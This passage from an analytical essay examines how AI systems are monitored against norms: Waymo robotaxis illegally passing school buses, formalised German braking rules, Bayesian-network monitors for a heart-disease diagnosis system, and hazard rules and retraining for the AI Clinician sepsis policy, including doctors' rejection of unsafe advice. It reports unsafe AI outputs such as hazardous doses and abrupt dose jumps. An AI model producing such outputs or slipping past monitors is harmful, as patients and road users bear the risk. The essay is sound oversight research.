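The recall does not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates Atlanta's first cases to May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. The violations also continued after the correction. Austin complained in its letter that five occurred after Waymo gave assurances on 5 November, but the company had only begun to install the update then, so those five are weak evidence that the update failed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally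 passing school buses* (2026) lists later violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which are stronger evidence and brought Austin's total to 24. Atlanta had recorded nine by the end of January, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. NHTSA has not yet established why. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

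### The right rule and the wrong fact

The violation of 12 January had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

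A shield could have enforced the rule that a car must stay still while a bus has its signals on, because a car that has already stopped can remain where it is. But a shield that took its labels from the same assistant would have let the car go. The district could detect the violation because the bus's own cameras provided a separate record, though the cameras cannot stop a car.

Five human drivers passed the same bus. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers of all kinds, so Waymo's 24 were a tiny share. Pickford replied that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester were not cited again. "The Waymos were not learning", he told The Texas Tribune (2026). The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because it sets individual drivers against a fleet that may meet far more buses than any one person does. Violations per encounter would be a fairer measure for both.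 Waymo says its cars have thousands of encounters with school buses each week and do better than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (2026).

Pickford is still right that enforcement works differently for automated cars. A fine gives a person a reason to drive differently the next day, but a car's software does not change until the company finds and corrects the fault. The district therefore asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused.

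### Braking "without reason"

Many traffic rules are harder to apply than the school-bus rule because they depend on judgement. § 4(1) of the StVO requires a safe distance and also restricts when the driver in front may brake. Maierhofer and colleagues restate this restriction as a ban on braking abruptly without reason, and replace "without reason" with a test of the surrounding traffic. If the car has no vehicle ahead in its lane, braking harder than 2 m/s² counts as unnecessary. If there is a vehicle ahead and the gap is safe, the car must not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle. If the gap is too short, there is no limit on how hard the car may brake.

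The test is easy to compute, but it covers only some of the reasons for braking that a court might accept. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for a deer on an otherwise empty road breaks the rule, because the formula includes only other vehicles, while a car that slows at 1.9 m/s² to annoy the driver behind complies. Adding deer to the formula would fix that case but not a burst tyre or a police officer's signal, and nobody can list every good reason in advance.

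The translation into logic can also introduce mistakes that a lawyer reading only the restatement would miss. The printed definition of unnecessary braking has the form "if the car is braking, then one of these conditions holds". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so by this definition every car that is not braking brakes unnecessarily. The program evidently did not apply the definition as printed, since it found that 94.93% of vehicles complied. The definition should require both that the car is braking and that one of the conditions holds.

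Maierhofer and colleagues have a good reply to the general worry about vagueness. They argue that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. An automated car records its surroundings, so its conduct can be measured against exact limits. Regulators could then agree on a reaction time, braking rates and a period for recovering from a cut-in, and publish them as the standard for automated vehicles. Modelling choices would still be necessary, but a public body would make them, and manufacturers would know in advance how a monitor would assess their cars.

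This would work well for the safe distance, where the dispute is about a few numbers. It also has some precedent in technical standards. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates the dangerous situations in an international standard for automated driving into formulas. But the researchers chose the measure of safe distance themselves and note that other measures would also fit, so a regulator would have to choose both the measure and its values.

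Agreed numbers would help less with interpreting "without reason". Regulators could set 2 m/s² as the limit for abrupt braking, but someone would still have to decide whether an unlisted reason was good enough. A monitor could flag hard braking with no listed reason for human review instead of reporting it as a violation. At the rate in the highD recordings, people would have to review about one vehicle in twenty.

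## A diagnosis system checked against its hospital context

The safe-distance rule gives a yes-or-no answer for any two cars once someone has chosen a reaction time and braking rates. Medical knowledge is often less definite. A heart specialist may believe that a certain defect is less likely in a newborn who was short of oxygen at birth, but not rule it out. A yes-or-no rule can't express that belief, because it can only allow or forbid the diagnosis.

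Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, point out that various rule-based monitors overlook this kind of uncertainty. They keep the framework that Onnes proposed in 2022, in which people's expectations form a separate, readable model, but write this model as a Bayesian network instead of a set of rules. Their "normative model" replaces the norm base. It contains the monitored system's inputs and output, and context variables such as a hospital's protocol or further facts about the patient.

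### Expectations as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. If arrows lead from two diseases to a symptom, the symptom's table gives its probability for each combination of the diseases. Together the tables determine the probability of every combination of values, so software can compute how likely any variable's value is, given what is known about the others. Developers can estimate the tables from data or get them from experts.

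Onnes, Dastani and colleagues (2024), in *Extending Idioms for Bayesian Network Construction with Qualitative Constraints*, give a small example with invented probabilities. Lung cancer has a probability of 20% and coronary artery disease 25%, and either can cause chest pain:

| Lung cancer | Coronary artery disease | Probability of chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 75% |
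| No | Yes | 70% |
| No | No | 10% |

By these numbers, 35.75% of patients have chest pain, and 18.5% have both chest pain and coronary artery disease. The probability that a patient with chest pain has coronary artery disease is therefore 18.5/35.75, or about 52%. If the doctor also knows that the patient has lung cancer, the probability drops to 29%, because the cancer already accounts for the pain.

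Onnes and colleagues use this network to discuss how to build such networks, but it also illustrates the purpose of their monitor. Suppose a diagnosis system receives only the symptom and reports the more likely diagnosis. For a patient with chest pain it reports coronary artery disease, which is right slightly more often than not. The hospital's file shows that this patient has lung cancer, so the answer is probably wrong. The system may be as accurate as its inputs allow, but this answer still needs a warning.

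### Measuring whether the output fits the input

The monitor needs a number that expresses how badly an output o fits an input i. The simplest candidate is the likelihood, the probability of the whole case, with an alarm whenever it is very low. Johansson and Falkman used this to look for unusual ship movements. However, this method can also flag correct outputs when the case is rare. Suppose a disease affects one baby in 10,000 and always produces a sign that one baby in 5,000 has. A baby with both is a one-in-10,000 case, so a likelihood monitor would probably raise an alarm, even though the diagnosis is quite reasonable because half the babies with the sign have the disease.

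Finn Jensen and colleagues proposed a better candidate in 1990, the conflict measure. It compares how often the observations would occur together if they were unrelated with how often they do so according to the network:

conflict(e₁, …, eₙ) = log [Pr(e₁) × … × Pr(eₙ) / Pr(e₁ and … and eₙ)]

Observations that belong together occur jointly more often than they would by chance, which makes the fraction smaller than 1 and its logarithm negative. A positive logarithm means the observations fit together badly. Nielsen and Jensen (2006), in *On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants*, applied the measure to sensor readings from a coal-fired power station. They modelled only normal operation because faults were too rare and too varied to model. In one recording, the conflict turned positive at observation 1,136 and stayed positive. According to the engineers, a pipe carrying coal had clogged somewhere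 between observations 1,100 and 1,144.

In a power station, readings that disagree with one another are what the operators want to hear about. A monitor for a diagnosis system has to judge the diagnosis, whereas disagreement among the symptoms is a fact about the patient. Onnes and colleagues therefore subtract the conflict within the input from the conflict of input and output together. The probabilities of the individual symptoms cancel, which leaves their measure, IOconfl:

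IOconfl(o, i) = log [Pr(o) × Pr(i) / Pr(o and i)]

All three probabilities come from the normative model and are conditional on the context, such as the patient's lung cancer. Pr(o and i) equals Pr(i) × Pr(o given i), so the formula simplifies to

IOconfl(o, i) = log [Pr(o) / Pr(o given i)]

The measure compares the probability of the diagnosis before and after the monitor takes the symptoms into account. For the baby with the rare disease, it is the logarithm of 0.0001/0.5, which is far below zero, so there is no conflict.

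The subtraction can change the verdict in either direction. The next table uses invented numbers for two patients. Each patient has two findings and a diagnosis that had a 5% probability before the findings were considered. Each finding occurs in 10% of patients, so by chance alone the two would occur together in 1%.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| How often the findings occur together | 0.1% | 9% |
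| Conflict within the input | 2.30 | −2.20 |
| Probability of the diagnosis given the findings | 25% | 1% |
| IOconfl | −1.61 | 1.61 |
| Jensen's measure (sum of the two conflicts) | 0.69 | −0.59 |

Jensen's measure is positive for the first patient, although the findings make the diagnosis five times as likely as before, and negative for the second, although the findings make it one fifth as likely. Nielsen and Jensen had warned that strongly correlated readings can hide a conflict elsewhere, as they do for the second patient.

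The subtraction also discards the conflict within the input, which is useful information. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (2013) defines conflict as a sign that a network is no longer valid for the data at hand and that its results are therefore unreliable. If the first patient's findings almost never occur together, the normative model itself may not fit this patient, and its 25% may be unreliable. A hospital could report this conflict separately, as a warning about the monitor rather than the diagnosis.

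### A threshold that turns out to be simple

IOconfl is positive exactly when the input makes the output less likely. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij argue in *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks* that this isn't necessarily what a monitor should flag, so zero may not be the right threshold. A threshold of zero would flag a diagnosis whose probability drops from 80% to 70%, even though it is still by far the most likely one. It would also miss the patient with lung cancer. Chest pain raises that patient's probability of coronary artery disease from 25% to 29%, so the measure is negative even though the system's answer is probably wrong.

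They derive another threshold from an assumption about the monitored system, which is that it always returns the output it computes to be most likely. The derivation has four steps:

1. If there are r possible outputs, their probabilities add up to 1, so the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/r.
2. If the normative model agrees with the system about the case, then Pr(o given i) is at least 1/r in the normative model too.
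3. Dividing Pr(o) by a number that is at least 1/r gives at most r × Pr(o), so IOconfl is at most log(r × Pr(o)).
4. A higher value therefore means that the two models disagree, possibly because of the context, and the monitor should flag the output.

The rule is to flag an output if IOconfl(o, i) > log(r × Pr(o)). Onnes and colleagues call this threshold dynamic because Pr(o) changes with the output and the context. But Pr(o) also appears in the measure, so it cancels:

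log [Pr(o) / Pr(o given i)] > log [r × Pr(o)]

1 / Pr(o given i) > r

Pr(o given i) < 1/r

The monitor flags an output exactly when its probability, given the input and the context, is below 1/r. Onnes and colleagues mention this condition in their derivation, but they don't conclude that the dynamic threshold amounts to a fixed limit on one probability. A hospital that only wanted to know which outputs are flagged could read that probability from the network without computing a conflict, though it would still need the context, which changes the probability.

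Suppose a system chooses among six diagnoses and returns one that had a probability of 0.05 before the symptoms were considered. The threshold is log(6 × 0.05), or −1.20. If the symptoms raise the probability to 0.10, IOconfl is log(0.05/0.10), or −0.69. This is above the threshold, so the monitor flags the diagnosis, as it does whenever the symptoms leave the probability below 1/6. If they raise it to 0.20, IOconfl is −1.39, which is below the threshold, and the diagnosis passes.

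A diagnosis with a probability of 0.20 passes even if the normative model gives another diagnosis 0.60. A stricter monitor could flag every output that isn't the most likely one in context. It would catch this case, but would also raise an alarm over a diagnosis at 0.40 when another is at 0.41, and it would in effect make the normative model a second diagnosis system that the first has to match. Onnes and colleagues note that a normative model is not designed to predict the output. When there are only two possible outputs, the two rules flag the same outputs, so either would flag coronary artery disease in the patient with lung cancer.

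The limit has no medical basis. If the developers split one of the six diagnoses into two subtypes, 1/r falls from 16.7% to 14.3%, and a different diagnosis at 15% now passes although nothing about the patient has changed. The derivation also fails for a system that doesn't always return the most likely answer. A cautious system might report a deadly infection at a probability of 10% so that a doctor rules it out first. The monitor would flag this sensible output whenever there were fewer than ten possible outputs. Onnes and colleagues accept that the right choice of measure and threshold depends on the field and on how much harm false alarms and missed warnings do, but the formula accounts for neither harm.

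### The test on a heart-disease network

Onnes and colleagues compared the methods using CHILD, an existing network for the preliminary diagnosis of congenital heart disease from information reported by telephone. Its developers built it by hand with medical experts at the Great Ormond Street Hospital for Sick Children in London. The full network served as the normative model.

The monitored system diagnosed the disease from four reports, on grunting, carbon dioxide, the chest X-ray and enlargement of the heart's left ventricle. The two context variables were the baby's age band and whether the baby had suffered birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen at birth. The four reports can take 40 combinations of values. For each combination, the researchers checked the system's most likely diagnosis in all six contexts, which gave 240 cases.

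| Method | Cases flagged, out of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen's measure, threshold 0 | 28 | 11.7% |
| IOconfl, threshold 0 | 12 | 5.0% |
| IOconfl, threshold log(r × Pr(o)) | 5 | 2.1% |

One of the five concerned Fallot, a congenital heart defect, which the system diagnosed from a particular set of reports, including no grunting and a patchy, asymmetric X-ray. Jensen's measure flagged the diagnosis in all six contexts, while IOconfl with a threshold of zero flagged it in none. With the new threshold, the monitor flagged it only for babies in the youngest age band, up to three days, who had suffered birth asphyxia. Onnes and colleagues conclude that doctors should question the diagnosis in such babies, even though the reports point to it.

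The researchers wanted this kind of warning, but their test was almost certain to produce it. Instead of using an independently trained system, they made one from CHILD itself by averaging over every variable except the four reports and the disease, so that any disagreement would come from the context. The system's probability for a diagnosis is therefore a weighted average of the network's probabilities in the six contexts. Since this average is at least 1/r for the diagnosis the system returns, the probability in at least one context must also reach 1/r. The new threshold therefore could not have flagged any diagnosis in all six contexts, whatever the medical facts. The other two methods had no such guarantee. A real system would also differ from the normative model for other reasons, such as different training data, and the monitor could not tell these differences from the effects of context.

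The test also does not show which method is best. No one had determined which of the 240 outputs were unacceptable, so five flags may mean fewer false alarms or more missed errors. Onnes and colleagues say that settling this would require a paediatric cardiologist and a judgement of CHILD's own quality. The percentages do not show how often alarms would occur in a hospital, because the test counted every combination of reports and context once, however rare it is in practice.

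The test also may not have used the kind of model that Onnes and colleagues want. They want a prescriptive model, which represents what a hospital accepts, and they cite earlier work that put treatment protocols into Bayesian networks. CHILD contains expert knowledge about which diseases babies have, but no protocol, so a flag in this test means that the diagnosis is improbable for such a baby. An improbable diagnosis is close to an unacceptable one, because a diagnosis is supposed to be true. But a treatment can be probable and still unacceptable, because a common treatment may break the protocol.

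### Compared with yes-or-no rules

A network has a clear advantage when facts are missing or doubtful. In the hospital example from the beginning, the monitor reported a violation whenever it found no specialist's approval on file, even if the specialist had approved the drug by telephone. A network can have separate variables for the approval and its entry in the file. Nielsen and Jensen recommend the same for sensors, with a hidden variable for the true value behind each reading. Suppose specialists approve the drug in 30% of the cases where the program recommends it, and staff forget to record one approval in five. If the file contains no approval, the chance that a specialist did approve the drug is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.70), or 8%. The monitor could then report a probable violation and leave the doctor to check by telephone.

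A network also combines several weak pieces of evidence without a separate rule for every combination. CHILD has no written rule that excludes a diagnosis because of age or birth asphyxia. The Fallot warning came from the probabilities for these two factors together with the reports.

The hospital loses the ability to trace a verdict to a written rule, which the Pac-Man supervisor's log allows. A flag from the Bayesian monitor means only that a probability fell below 1/r. People can inspect the tables that produced it, but none of them contains an explicit norm that the output broke. Onnes and colleagues leave it to future work to trace a flag to a particular rule or protocol, and suggest adapting an existing method for attributing anomalies.

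After each alarm at the power station, Nielsen and Jensen's program repeatedly removed the reading that contributed most to the conflict, until the conflict fell below a threshold. For the clogged pipe, it singled out the sensor measuring the coal's water content. The network had no variable for a clogged pipe, so the program could only point to the reading that fitted worst. A medical monitor might similarly point to the X-ray when the real reason for the flag was a protocol that the network represented only through its numbers.

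Rules and probabilities can be combined, because a strict rule can be written as a probability of 0 or 1 in a table. Onnes and colleagues (2024) describe a pattern from criminal cases in which exactly one of several versions of events can be true, for example two possible murder weapons that would leave the same injury. Entries of 0 and 1 enforce this, whatever the other probabilities are. *Building a stronger case* (van Leeuwen, Verbrugge and colleagues, 2024) places "counts as" rules inside a network, so that it shows both how well the evidence supports a story and whether the story meets the legal definition of an offence.

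IOconfl is undefined when a hospital's protocol forbids an output outright in some context. The output then has a probability of 0 both before and after the symptoms are taken into account, so the formula divides 0 by 0. Onnes and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis, although an outright ban is the simplest kind of norm a hospital could have. The equivalent test still works, because 0 is below 1/r.

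### Who supplies the numbers

The 2023 papers leave open how a hospital would build a normative model. Utrecht University's page *A.T. (Annet) Onnes MSc* dates the project, "Monitoring and constraining adaptive systems", from September 2020 to September 2025. The project's later work turned to this problem. Renooij's *Publications* lists two further papers with Onnes, both about constructing networks, and no further test of the conflict measure.

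The 2024 paper shows how easily hand-built tables can go wrong. Modellers often start from an idiom, a reusable piece of graph for a common pattern of reasoning. The chest-pain network follows an idiom for two diseases with a shared symptom. Its description says that confirming one disease should make the other less likely, but the graph alone doesn't ensure this. Onnes and colleagues give a second set of probabilities for chest pain that also look reasonable: 80% with both diseases, 50% with cancer only, 35% with coronary artery disease only, and 30% with neither. Each disease still makes pain more likely, but learning that a patient in pain has lung cancer raises the probability of coronary artery disease from 30% to 35%, whereas the first set lowered it from 52% to 29%. A monitor built on the second set would therefore count the cancer as support for the diagnosis.

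Their remedy is to attach a constraint to the idiom. For two diseases A and B, it requires

Pr(pain given both) × Pr(pain given neither) ≤ Pr(pain given only A) × Pr(pain given only B)

The first set satisfies this, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 is less than 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525. The second fails, because 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 is more than 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175. Software could make this check while the expert is still entering numbers. The check would detect a mistake in the direction of an effect, but not one in its size. With a limit of 1/r, the size can determine whether the monitor raises a flag.

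Onnes presented the project's results in a talk in Groningen in November 2025, *User-centric Bayesian Network Construction for Hybrid Intelligence* (Onnes, 2025). By then, the aim was a standard method that would let domain experts who work alongside the AI system build and adjust monitoring networks themselves, with minimal help from modelling specialists. This would suit a hospital that wants to change its protocol without waiting for a programmer, as a norm base would allow.

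Adjusting a network is riskier than adding a rule, however, because a new variable can shift probabilities throughout the model. *Inverse Marginalisation for Safely Expanding Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout and Renooij, 2025) studies an operation that adds variables without changing the probabilities already in the network. It is concerned with validated clinical systems, whose owners are often reluctant to make updates that would require recertification. A hospital could use this operation to add a context variable, such as birth asphyxia, to a validated diagnostic network, but a specialist would still need to say how much birth asphyxia should count against each diagnosis.

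## A sepsis treatment policy checked against clinicians' hazard rules

Listing a few treatment decisions that specialists would call dangerous takes much less expert judgement than deciding how much each fact about a patient should count for or against every diagnosis. Researchers at Imperial College London and the University of York made such a list for the AI Clinician, a learned policy that recommends drug doses for sepsis (a severe infection with organ failure).

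Doctors give patients with sepsis intravenous fluids, which maintain blood volume, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood. Too much fluid builds up in the body, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. The Imperial group published the AI Clinician in 2018. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. In training, it received a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not. It chooses among five dose levels each for fluids and vasopressors, which gives 25 combinations.

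Nothing in the original policy ruled out an obviously dangerous dose. *Rewards and reprimands* (University of York, 2022), an account by two of the Imperial researchers, compares such a dose to a self-driving car reversing into a wall.

### Four hazards and their thresholds

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) started from the risk of giving too much or too little of each drug. Expert clinicians then refined four hazardous scenarios over several rounds, constrained by what the records contained. The scenarios use two pressures, both in millimetres of mercury. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

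| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Hazardous decisions by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor (over 0.65 µg per kg per minute) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Arterial pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
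| D | Arterial pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid (over 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The counts cover 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012.

The thresholds act as constitutive norms. In scenario A, for example, an arterial pressure below 55 counts as dangerously low. A labeller can apply the thresholds easily because the records contain the measurements, but the choice of thresholds is open to dispute. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that medicine has no clear cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so they repeated their comparison over a range of thresholds. They also call central venous pressure a poor measure of fluid volume, but the data contained no closer measure.

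### Doctors and policy under the same rules

The researchers compared the doctors' decision in each recorded situation with the one the policy would have made. They checked the policy on old records before any use on patients, and did not attach a monitor to a running system.

| | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.04% |
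| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.92% |

The doctors' figures for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than their total here, possibly because some decisions fall under two scenarios. The original policy made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in C was not statistically significant.

This doesn't establish that the policy was safer than the doctors, because some doctors probably had good reasons to break the rules. Festor and colleagues give the example of bleeding around the brain, where doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn active treatment, but expect that some dying patients with untreated low blood pressure remained. In scenario A, doctors were also more likely to leave low pressure untreated in patients with less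 organ failure, perhaps because they judged these patients could tolerate it.

A defeasible rule could include each of these exceptions, but only if the records showed when the exception applied. The rule in scenario A classes more than half of the doctors' decisions for patients with low blood pressure as hazardous. That share is so high that either doctors often neglect such patients or the rule misses something the doctors knew.

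### What retraining achieved and what it cost

Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for every recorded decision that matched a scenario, much as Neufeld punished violations when training a Pac-Man agent. They chose the penalty by trial and error. The retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors and 6% fewer than the original policy. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct untreated low blood pressure.

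Even so, the policy would have made nearly 19,000 hazardous decisions. The researchers counted them in the same records they had used for training, so the policy might do worse with new patients. A filter like the Pac-Man supervisor could have removed all of these hazardous recommendations, because each rule depends only on recorded measurements and always leaves other doses available. The filter would also block the justified exceptions, but a doctor making the final decision could still prescribe those doses.

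The policy's estimated value, or expected total reward, fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, while the doctors' was 0. The drop doesn't measure lost survival, because the retrained policy's reward includes the new penalties and its value would probably be lower even if its patients did equally well. The researchers estimated these values from records of treatments that doctors had chosen, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to judge a policy from data on someone else's decisions. The figures therefore don't show that the policy would save more patients than doctors do.

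### A limit on sudden changes

All four scenarios concern a single decision, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) examines a hazard that arises between two decisions, a sudden change in vasopressor dose. The body clears half a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse. A sudden increase can send blood pressure too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors normally change the dose gradually.

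The researchers tested a deep-learning policy, related to the AI Clinician, that chose each dose from the patient's current state. Suppose two patients have the same readings, but one is already on the highest dose and the other is on none. If the policy uses only the readings and recommends the highest dose for both, the second patient's dose jumps from zero to the maximum. The policy's inputs included vasopressors received, so it may have had some information about earlier doses. But the inputs did not include the change from the previous dose, and nothing in training discouraged large jumps.

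Jia and colleagues added this change as an input and penalised the largest jumps. They then counted how many of 2,160 test patients would have had at least one jump from no vasopressor to the highest level, or the reverse.

| | Patients with such a jump | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 57 (2.6%) | 7.16 |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 170 (7.9%) | 8.07 |

The drop in estimated value is easier to interpret here because the reward used for the estimates did not include the penalty. The modified policy lost 2.83 points of the original's 3.74-point advantage over the doctors, about three quarters. If the estimates are right, most of the apparent benefit depended on behaviour that the new penalty discouraged.

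The threshold also misses some abrupt changes. The penalty applies only to dose changes above 0.75 µg per kg per minute, and the typical doses at the five vasopressor levels are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it is neither penalised nor counted, although it is nearly as abrupt as a jump from 0 to 0.786. Jia and colleagues do report that the modified policy's doses were much smoother overall.

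*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, a later paper by Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), describes how the team found this hazard. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers worked through the ways vasopressors could be given wrongly, using prompts such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". Under "incorrect", they identified the wrong drug, the wrong dose and a sudden change of dose. They skipped the prompt "early", leaving a gap in their rules, because researchers are still investigating whether doctors should give vasopressors sooner.

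The resulting requirement was that sudden changes in dose should be "close to clinician practice". Jia and colleagues consider that the modified policy meets this requirement, though it makes such changes about three times as often as doctors do. A filter could enforce the limit more strictly if its labeller stored each patient's previous dose, the kind of memory that restraining bolts gave the merchant.

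### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

The AI Clinician is meant to advise doctors, so a doctor could catch a hazardous dose that the policy still recommends. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested whether doctors would do so in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), which put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. The ward had a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

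Each doctor saw six patients and prescribed both drugs before and after seeing a recommendation on a screen. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically.

The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. The colleague would probably have rejected it, but the experiment did not test that. About 13 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague intervened, and in about six of those cases the doctor did not ask for a senior opinion.

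For each doctor, the nurse also followed a script to argue against the doctor's decision on one of the unsafe recommendations. Two junior doctors who had stopped the recommendation changed their minds and accepted it. The other 36 doctors kept to their decisions.

The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped matters too, because unsafe advice would be much rarer in practice than in the experiment. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, roughly the AI Clinician's rate under the four rules. At the rates in the simulation, doctors would stop about 17 of the 20, along with 284 of the 980 safe ones. Some of those 284 refusals might be reasonable disagreements about the dose, but a refusal would be a poor sign that the advice was dangerous. A program that applied the hazard rules could help by marking recommendations that broke one. It would miss hazards the rules didn't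 cover, such as giving a large amount of fluid quickly to a patient with heart failure, which Festor and colleagues listed in 2022 as a case for future rules.

Doctors can also replace poor advice with a better treatment, which a filter cannot do. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical-care physicians in the United States imperfect advice on six difficult cases. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions; they would have done so in only 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose it in 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a weak recommendation prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment.

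### Whether explanations helped

In the simulated ward, every recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the policy rated the recommended dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important facts about the patient, and the three most influential training examples. In theory, a doctor could use these to notice that the advice was based on something irrelevant.

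*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. There was no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how much they looked at them.

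Every doctor saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations changed how often doctors rejected unsafe advice. The 2023 study by Nagendran and colleagues did compare advice with and without an explanation, using written cases shown on a computer to 86 intensive-care doctors. The explanation listed the facts about the patient that had mattered most to the recommendation.

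| What the doctors saw | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that other doctors had prescribed | 70 ml/h | 0.04 µg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation | 90 ml/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |

The changes are relative to doctors who saw only the case. Adding the explanation did not make the advice more influential. Some participants said the listed facts did not seem physiologically plausible. The researchers had not deliberately made the advice unsafe, so this study doesn't show whether an explanation helps a doctor reject a dangerous dose. Testing that would require giving doctors unsafe advice and showing only some of them an explanation.

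### Whether the rules make learning unnecessary

In slides about this work, Festor raises the objection that if rules can define which decisions are safe, people already know the safe decision and do not need a learned system to find it.

The objection depends on equating a safe dose with the best dose. The four rules exclude certain doses but don't select one. Their conditions cover at most 158,028 of the 984,269 decision points (16%), assuming no two scenarios overlap. For the remaining 84% or more, the rules exclude nothing and all 25 combinations remain available.

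The rules also leave many combinations open where they do apply. Suppose a patient is on the highest vasopressor dose and the arterial pressure rises to 100. Scenario B rules out keeping that dose, and a strict limit on sudden changes would rule out stopping the drug at once. That leaves three vasopressor levels and five fluid levels, so the doctor or the policy can still choose from 15 combinations.

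In the simulated ward, doctors given the same information prescribed widely different doses before they saw any advice. Among the 19 doctors in the eye-tracking analysis, fluid doses differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml an hour. That difference is almost as large as the 240 ml an hour threshold in the 2022 study, above which any dose is counted as the maximum. The two researchers say in the University of York account that they don't necessarily know the ideal dose for a patient, but that it is well recognised that more fluid harms someone who already has too much.

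The objection is stronger when the rules allow only one action, as they do for a car stopped for a school bus.

For sepsis, the reply shows only that there is room for a learned policy, not that the AI Clinician chooses well. A program that gave every patient a middling dose of both drugs would never break any of the four rules, so it would break fewer rules than either the doctors or the retrained policy. It would also give vasopressors to many patients who did not need them. Avoiding the listed hazards is therefore weak evidence of good treatment. The AI Clinician's choices among the remaining doses are good only if patients do better on the doses it picks, and the 2022 study only estimates this from old records.

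## A welfare-benefit classifier examined by rules and by feature explanations

The researchers who checked the sepsis policy could test it only against four kinds of dangerous dose, because nobody had a complete list of correct treatments. Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, avoided this difficulty in 1993 by inventing a welfare benefit. He wrote its rules, used them to generate artificial applicants and their correct outcomes, and trained neural networks on these cases. He therefore knew the right answer in each case and what it ought to depend on.

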